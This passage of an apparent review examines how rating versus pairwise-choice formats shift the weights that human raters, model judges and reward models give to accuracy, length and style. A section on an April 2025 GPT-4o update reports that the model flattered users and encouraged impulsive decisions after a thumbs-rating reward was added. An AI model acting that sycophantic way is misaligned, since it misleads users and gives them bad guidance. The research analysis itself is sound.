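| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring worked better than choosing for the misleading pairs but worse for ordinary ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing when it chose between the answers in misleading pairs, so the appeal of the wrong answer must have influenced its choices. Choosing put GPT-4o at a much smaller disadvantage, about 2 percentage points, or six pairs. These results may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

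In the MT-Bench comparison, both people and models could call two answers equal when choosing between them, but the models' scores were whole numbers with no special rule for ties. For the misleading pairs, the researchers used finer scores averaged over the model's probabilities. This difference may explain part of the contrast between the two datasets.

Jeong and colleagues also asked models to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. This suggests the models often detected the flaw but gave it too little weight. But the explanation may not describe what produced the choice, so this is weaker evidence than seeing choices change after an experimenter removes the flaw.

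They then had the model analyse each answer alone before it saw both and chose. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. When the model analysed each answer separately but with both in view, accuracy was only 38% and 69%.

In all these conditions, the model ended by choosing between two answers. The conditions differed in whether it saw the other answer while analysing the first. For these two models, at least part of the problem therefore came from seeing both answers during the analysis, rather than from having to give a binary verdict. Separate analysis barely helped GPT-4o, which had little room to improve.

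Bansal and colleagues tried the opposite combination, in which the judge saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same both times, so a change in weights would have to come from seeing the answers together. They thought judges focus on different qualities when they see two answers. But this comparison also has no repeat of the same format to show how often ratings disagree by chance, and they didn't say whether people or a model gave these ratings.

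Comparing the paired ratings with the choices would have helped explain the inconsistency. If they agreed closely, seeing two answers together would probably be the main cause. If the paired ratings disagreed with the choices as much as the separate ratings did, the cause would more likely be noise or the switch from giving a number to choosing an answer.

Some developers try to remove the inconsistency instead of explaining it. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a model judge that is rewarded in training for giving scores and choices that match. This may make the judge more predictable, but a judge can be consistent and still overvalue an assertive tone in both formats.

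### Magnitude estimation of generated text

Researchers have occasionally asked people to judge generated text with magnitude estimation, the method Ponsot and colleagues used for loudness. In 2012, Siddharthan and Katsos used it to evaluate how computer-written text expressed causes. According to *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), people chose their own scale and compared every item with a fixed reference item.

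A later version, RankME, combines magnitude estimation with ranking. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes its use in a competition between systems that turned structured data into sentences. Workers saw five systems' outputs for the same data and ranked them by giving each a number, with ties allowed. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) had workers score three outputs at once, from 0 to 999, against a reference value of 100.

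The competition's organizers reported that RankME made people's ratings significantly more consistent than other methods did. But RankME differs from an ordinary 1-to-6 rating in several ways. People see several outputs together and have many more numbers to choose from. We can't tell from the overall improvement which change helped.

The organizers also tried to keep one quality from influencing judgments of another. They collected ratings of naturalness separately from ratings of overall quality, and they hid the original data while workers judged naturalness. Workers who don't know what a sentence was supposed to say can't mark it down for leaving something out, whatever kind of scale they use.

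The dialogue study measured readability and coherence with four methods: a 6-point scale, two forms of magnitude estimation, and ranking from best to worst. This design is good for comparing consistency, but it would need outputs with independently varied attributes to show whether any attribute gained weight.

RankME is also quite unlike the loudness task, in which listeners heard one sound at a time without a reference. A text version of the loudness task would have people read one answer at a time and either give it any number they liked or call it "good" or "bad".

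### Selecting answers with ratings or choices

If the two formats lead judges to value different things, reward models trained on ratings and on choices should select different answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

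People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they judged by choosing between the two answers, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Answers selected by the model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the model trained on choices won 45.1%.

When people rated the answers separately, the choice-trained model lost its advantage, gaining 4.3 points while the rating-trained model gained 5. Bansal and colleagues called this "evaluation inconsistency", because each format seemed to favour the reward model trained on the same format.

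Random errors in the training labels wouldn't easily explain such a pattern, because there is no obvious reason why they would make a reward model worse only when people judge in the other format. The pattern suggests that people's ratings and choices differ systematically, for example in how much weight people give to detail.

But the human results are not strong evidence for a match. With 553 instructions, each winning share has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The choice-trained model's 5.9-point lead when people chose is barely large enough to be convincing, and the rating-trained model's 0.7-point lead when people gave ratings could easily be chance. The lead changes by 6.6 points between the two formats, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the results are treated as independent. The margin may be smaller because the instructions were the same each time.

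The choice-trained model may also simply have been better. If separate ratings produced many ties, those ties would have pulled all the winning shares towards 50% and made its advantage harder to see. This could explain why its lead disappeared, even if what people valued did not change.

The researchers repeated the test in several ways with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The next table shows the choice-trained model's lead in percentage points. Negative numbers mean it was behind.

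| | Judged by choices | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, human judges | 5.9 | −0.7 |
| Reward models built on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model | 3.4 | −5.7 |
| Alpaca-7B trained further on the selected answers | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Ratings converted to pairwise preferences before training | 2.3 | −4.0 |

The differences run in the same direction in every test. Ties can't fully explain the negative figures in the last column, because they can shrink a lead but not reverse it. Both reward models in the last row were trained on pairwise preferences in the same way, so the training method is unlikely to be the whole cause. However, the tests are not fully independent, because the second and fourth rows use the same choice-trained model. The differences in the third row are also very small.

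In all the rows except the first, GPT-3.5-Turbo both produced the training labels and acted as the judge. If asking it to reason before rating changed which qualities affected its ratings, the same change could have appeared in both the training labels and the final judgments. Using human judges avoided this problem, but both reward models were still trained on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they couldn't test whether people's own ratings and choices would lead to the same result.

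## How format-dependent weights enter reward models

If raters weight accuracy and length differently in ratings and in choices, reward models trained on those judgments should learn different weights. Bansal and colleagues saw signs of this when they used two reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. But developers also process ratings and choices differently, which can make the reward models differ even when the raters' weights are the same.

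### Two losses

A loss is a measure of error that the developer minimizes during training. With ratings, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (R(x, y) − s)²

R(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives response y to prompt x, and s is the rater's mark. With choices, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians:

loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

The rater chose y₁ over y₂, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, as in logistic regression. The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the other, and about 3.05 if 3 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

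Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two attributes, accuracy and length:

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

If raters' marks rise in proportion to this sum, the squared-error loss recovers both weights, multiplied by a constant. If the same sum determines their choices, the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic regression on the differences in accuracy and length within each pair, and it recovers both weights multiplied by a different constant. The relative weights are therefore the same. With Gaussian attributes, this holds even if marks rise nonlinearly with the sum, for the reasons given earlier.

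Suppose raters weight accuracy at 0.8 and length at 0.6 when they give marks, but the reverse when they choose. Each loss will recover the weights for its own format, and more data will only make the two models differ more reliably. If one response is a standard deviation more accurate and the other is a standard deviation longer, the model trained on marks will score the more accurate response 0.2 higher, and the model trained on choices will score the longer one 0.2 higher.

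Real reward models are neural networks that must infer the attributes from the text. Length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so a network may rely on length more than the raters did. Differences between two reward models are therefore only indirect evidence about the raters' weights.

### Offsets, ties and prompts

A generous rater may add a point to every score. In a comparison, the extra point applies to both responses and cancels out. When responses are rated separately, the extra point remains, and if the generous raters happened to judge the longer responses, length will seem to matter more than it does. Developers can prevent this by assigning responses to raters at random or by estimating a separate constant for each rater.

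Prompts can cause a similar problem. Suppose an easy question gets responses of 100 and 150 words, which a rater marks 5 and 5.5. A hard question gets responses of 300 and 350 words, which the rater marks 3 and 3.5. On each question, the response with 50 more words gets half a point more. But a regression on all four marks that ignores the question associates every extra 50 words with a mark about 0.44 points lower, because the hard question has longer responses and lower marks. A pairwise model avoids this mistake because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

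The disadvantage is that pairwise scores are hard to compare across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if the reward model adds 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt. Such additions are harmless when a developer wants the best response to each prompt, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that they never change which language model has the highest average reward. But they matter when a developer wants to keep every response above a fixed standard. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the best pairwise model gave test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

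Ties matter too, because the basic Bradley-Terry loss doesn't allow for them and developers often discard them. If raters declare a tie whenever the two weighted sums are close, discarding ties makes the raters look more decisive but needn't change their relative weights. Discarding ties caused by disagreement between raters is a bigger problem. If some raters care mostly about accuracy and others mostly about length, their average preference will be near zero for pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter. Discarding those pairs leaves mainly pairs in which the more accurate response is also longer, which contain little information about how raters trade accuracy against length.

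### How selection enlarges a small difference

When developers use a reward model to pick the best of many responses, a small difference in weights can have a large effect. Suppose accuracy and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average shift in the attributes of the best of n responses is

shift = m × w / ‖w‖

Here w is the pair of weights, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 64 responses, m is about 2.34. The formula works because selection depends only on the weighted sum. The selected response has an unusually high sum, and the expected increase in each attribute is proportional to its weight.

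The two sets of weights above, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both have a norm ‖w‖ of 1. The first row of the table gives the shifts when accuracy and length are independent, and the other rows allow them to be correlated. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Correlation between accuracy and length | Weights 0.8 and 0.6 | Weights 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy +1.87, length +1.40 | Accuracy +1.40, length +1.87 |
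| 0.5 | Accuracy +2.12, length +1.92 | Accuracy +1.92, length +2.12 |
| −0.5 | Accuracy +1.62, length +0.65 | Accuracy +0.65, length +1.62 |

If the attributes are independent, swapping the weights reduces the gain in accuracy by a quarter. To get the same accuracy with the second set of weights, the developer would have to pick from roughly 670 responses instead of 64. But the two reward models would disagree on only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs, so testing their accuracy on ordinary pairs might easily not reveal the difference.

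The gap in accuracy depends heavily on how length and accuracy are related. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, selecting for one brings much of the other. If writing more tends to introduce errors, the gap doubles from about 0.5 to about 1 standard deviation.

### Weights in existing preference data

Several groups have estimated which attributes influence people's choices between AI responses. The most public example uses votes from Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena), a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the site, adjusted its ranking for answer length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). The ranking changed, which suggests that style had influenced the votes.

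A regression can adjust for differences in style by giving each model its own score and adding terms for those differences. But style may be correlated with quality that the regression doesn't measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to the emotional tone of answers and warned that a positive tone might be correlated with better content.

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared people's preferences with those of 32 language models, using pairs of responses from real conversations. They found that people were less sensitive to errors, favoured responses that supported their own views, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Their regressions estimate how likely a response is to win when it is better on one property and equal on the others. These estimates are close to decision weights, but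 they compare judges rather than formats.

These analyses start with a list of attributes the researchers think might matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the attributes automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complicated data into a few recurring features, on the differences between the two responses in each pair. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words and a logistic regression to estimate its effect on people's choices, holding length constant.

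Their method produced up to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. These features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, so they capture much but not all of what influenced people's choices. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results show little about the weight people gave to accuracy.

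People in all the datasets tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences differed or even reversed.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
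| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

In Anthropic's data, jokes were unpopular and annotators preferred responses that avoided unethical requests, whereas LMArena's visitors voted against refusals. The result for sustainability seems to come from the prompts. Most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, but the answers often mentioned sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question.

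Noisier choices would make all these effects smaller but couldn't reverse a preference, so the datasets do differ in what raters prefer. They also differ in their raters, prompts and responses. Comparing weights from a dataset of ratings with weights from a separate dataset of choices would therefore provide very little evidence about the effect of format.

People within one dataset can also have opposite preferences. Annotators for Community Alignment mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. This is another reason to compare ratings and choices from the same people.

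Two other studies made useful comparisons, but neither isolated the effect of format. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a similar method to compare people with model judges. For example, answering a sensitive request instead of refusing raised a response's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points less when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when people were. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that language models' priorities were closer to people's when the models evaluated text than when they wrote it. A model's apparent weights can therefore change with the task, but writing differs from judging far more than rating differs from choosing.

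None of these studies seems to have estimated weights from both ratings and choices of the same responses.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

To build the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, gave annotators a prompt and two responses. The annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

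The two formats agreed far more than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Coarse ratings therefore explain some of the disagreement between formats, as they do for the model judges in *TrustJudge*.

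The high correlation doesn't show that people's ratings and choices normally agree. The annotators had both responses available while rating and stated their preference immediately afterwards, so they could compare the responses in both tasks and had good reason to stay consistent. The researchers also reduced noise by removing the annotations that differed most from the others. For preferences, they used the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart.

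Position is the only feature of the responses with published figures in both formats, and the second response had almost the same advantage in each. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. They gave the second response a higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. The second response may have come from better models more often, or annotators may have favoured what they read last.

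A researcher could use the public data to estimate other weights, for example by regressing the difference in helpfulness, and separately the stated preference, on the differences in correctness and verbosity. But for preferences, annotators were instructed to prioritize how well a response followed instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal. If length had a different weight in preferences than in ratings, these rules might be the reason.

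The annotators also explained their preferences in writing. A language model classified 61% of the explanations as discussing correctness, 24% as discussing length, and only 6% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but the annotators also knew from the guidelines which reasons were acceptable, and people don't always know what influenced them.

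Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of judgment. Besides the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, they tried two versions that used the strength of the preference, m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts m from the difference in scores, which trains the model to separate the two scores more when one response is much better. The scaled version multiplies the whole loss by m, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

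They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training method | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

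The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgments. The best rating model scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. With about 3,000 test items, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Using both kinds of judgment gave a slightly higher score, which fits the idea that the two kinds contain different information.

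Results vary more by category. The model trained on ratings did better on safety than the ordinary pairwise model and worse on reasoning. This doesn't show that the two formats taught different priorities, because the margin model learned from the same preferences as the ordinary one and still matched the rating model on safety, so changing the loss had as large an effect there as changing the format. Overall accuracy can't show it either, because two models that weight the criteria differently can get the same number of pairs right.

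*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extended the comparison to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. It simulated all six with an existing expert model. This is a good way to test learning methods, but it can't show whether people's priorities change with the kind of feedback they give.

### The case for graded feedback

Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary choices are the wrong data for training language models, even if raters have the same priorities in every format. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers. Binary choice counts each improvement as one win, so the second model wins two comparisons to one. A developer who cares much more about the medical error would want the first model.

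In the proof, two developers agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would give identical binary answers, so any training method must produce the same model for both. If the developers prefer different models, the shared model will be wrong for at least one of them.

Defenders of binary choice usually reply that noisy choices contain information about the strength of a preference. The Bradley-Terry model estimates a stronger preference when people choose one response over another 95% of the time than when they do so 60% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum answer that equally consistent choices can have different stakes. Nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with it, and nearly everyone will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice.

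They also point out that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, so the data can't show how consistent people would be. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can combine many pairs that differ in accuracy, just as the loudness researchers combined single answers to hundreds of noises.

To collect graded answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. The annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice.

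In one experiment, the models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge whole models. Training on payments favoured the model that the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on binary choices. This supports the main argument fairly directly, because the experiment checked both methods against the annotators' preferences between models.

The researchers then trained a full language model on each kind of label. The two versions produced the preferred response about equally often, in 51.6% of cases for payments and 51.1% for choices. The model trained on payments did better when the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%), while the model trained on choices did better when they differed in style (66.7% against 55.6%). The style percentages match 6 and 5 out of 9, so there may have been very few style cases.

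If the binary labels recorded which response the annotators would pay for, as they did with the simulated rewards in another experiment, the raters' weights can't explain this pattern. The labels would, however, discard the size of each preference. For example, out of 1,000 pairs, 50 might differ in a serious error worth 10 points and 950 in style worth 1 point. Style would then account for 95% of the wins but only about 66% of the total value. A model that can't learn everything will give more weight to style if every win counts the same.

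Asking annotators for payments may also change the weights they give. In the studies of choice and pricing described earlier, people who named a price gave less weight to the most important attribute and more weight to attributes expressed in money. An annotator might therefore offer a lot to correct an error in a tax calculation and too little to correct one in advice about a friendship. But Whitfill and Slocum's annotators priced the difference between two responses, which is similar to judging how strongly they preferred one. In Fischer and Hawkins's experiments, such judgments were much like choices. We would need payments, ratings and choices for the same responses to know which pattern applies.

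### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

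A simple sum shows how this can happen. If a developer adds a second reward, R₂, to the main one, R₁, the model learns from

R = R₁ + c × R₂

When developers add a second reward to the main one, multiplied by a coefficient c, each attribute's total weight is its weight in the main reward plus c times its weight in the second. Suppose the main reward gives empty agreement with the user a weight of −0.2, and a second reward based on thumbs ratings gives it 0.6. If c is 0.2, the total is −0.08 and the model learns to avoid it, but if c is 0.5, the total is +0.10 and the model learns to produce it. This invented example shows that the weights developers give to different signals can matter as much as the weights raters give to attributes within each signal.

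The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the binary format, because users' thumbs ratings differ from paid ratings in other ways. Users rated answers to their own questions, and only when they felt like it. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions under written guidelines. A user may be judging whether they liked the answer, while a paid rater judges whether it is good. Thumbs ratings also apply to one answer at a time, whereas paid raters often compare two. Any of these differences could give agreement more weight.

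The update also changed several other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which concerns when people judge an answer rather than how they express the judgment.

OpenAI's pre-release tests are also some evidence against blaming thumbs ratings alone. A small group of users tried the new model, and the company considered their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The overall results looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each measure, but the side-by-side comparisons evidently didn't raise enough concern to stop the release.

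### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to collect judgments in the format that suits their intended use. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering training data with models trained on ratings, because their scores have a fixed meaning, and using pairwise models for reinforcement learning, mainly because these were the most accurate. This advice is sensible given what the scores can do, but it doesn't establish which weights are right. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers may best predict what users will like, including answers that flatter them.

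Developers could also collect both formats for a shared set of responses. Measuring a format effect would require the precautions described earlier, such as using the same people for both tasks, balancing the order and repeating some judgments. Raters should also follow the same guidelines in both formats and, in the rating task, see only one response at a time. A few thousand pairs might be enough for a handful of attributes, and developers could collect the rest of the data in whichever format is cheaper.

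With both kinds of data, a developer can fit a model that gives each attribute a shared weight and an adjustment for each format:

weight in format f = shared weight + adjustment for format f

If the adjustments are close to zero, the developer can combine ratings and choices without worrying much about the format. Movva and colleagues used a similar model to give each annotator their own weights. Personalizing only the preference for paragraphs or lists improved predictions of people's choices by up to about 1 percentage point of AUC, using up to 16 conversations per person. This suggests such adjustments are practical, though the gain may be modest. The developer still has to choose which format's weights to use in the final reward, and can't determine this from the data.

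Another approach is to score qualities separately and combine the scores using weights that the developer states openly. Raters would judge accuracy and clarity one at a time, without having to trade them off in an overall verdict. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher overall than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring the qualities separately improved language models' judgments, especially of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. People's overall impression of an answer may still influence their scores for each quality.

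Training a reward model on separate scores can make it slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues' model trained on all five HelpSteer2 attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for the model trained only on helpfulness. They chose the weights that gave the best RewardBench score, so the weights don't show what they valued. A developer who instead sets weights by what they value has to account for how much each attribute's scores vary. If accuracy has twice the weight of clarity but its scores vary only half as much, the two will have about the same influence on which response scores higher.

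Developers can also correct a particular weight directly. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena votes that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals and reversed 1,000 of them. A small reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of safety tests right, up from 8.9%; guessing would get 25%. Its performance on other tests stayed about the same. Reversing votes works whether the unwanted weight came from the format, the users or the prompts, but the developer has to know which preference to look for.
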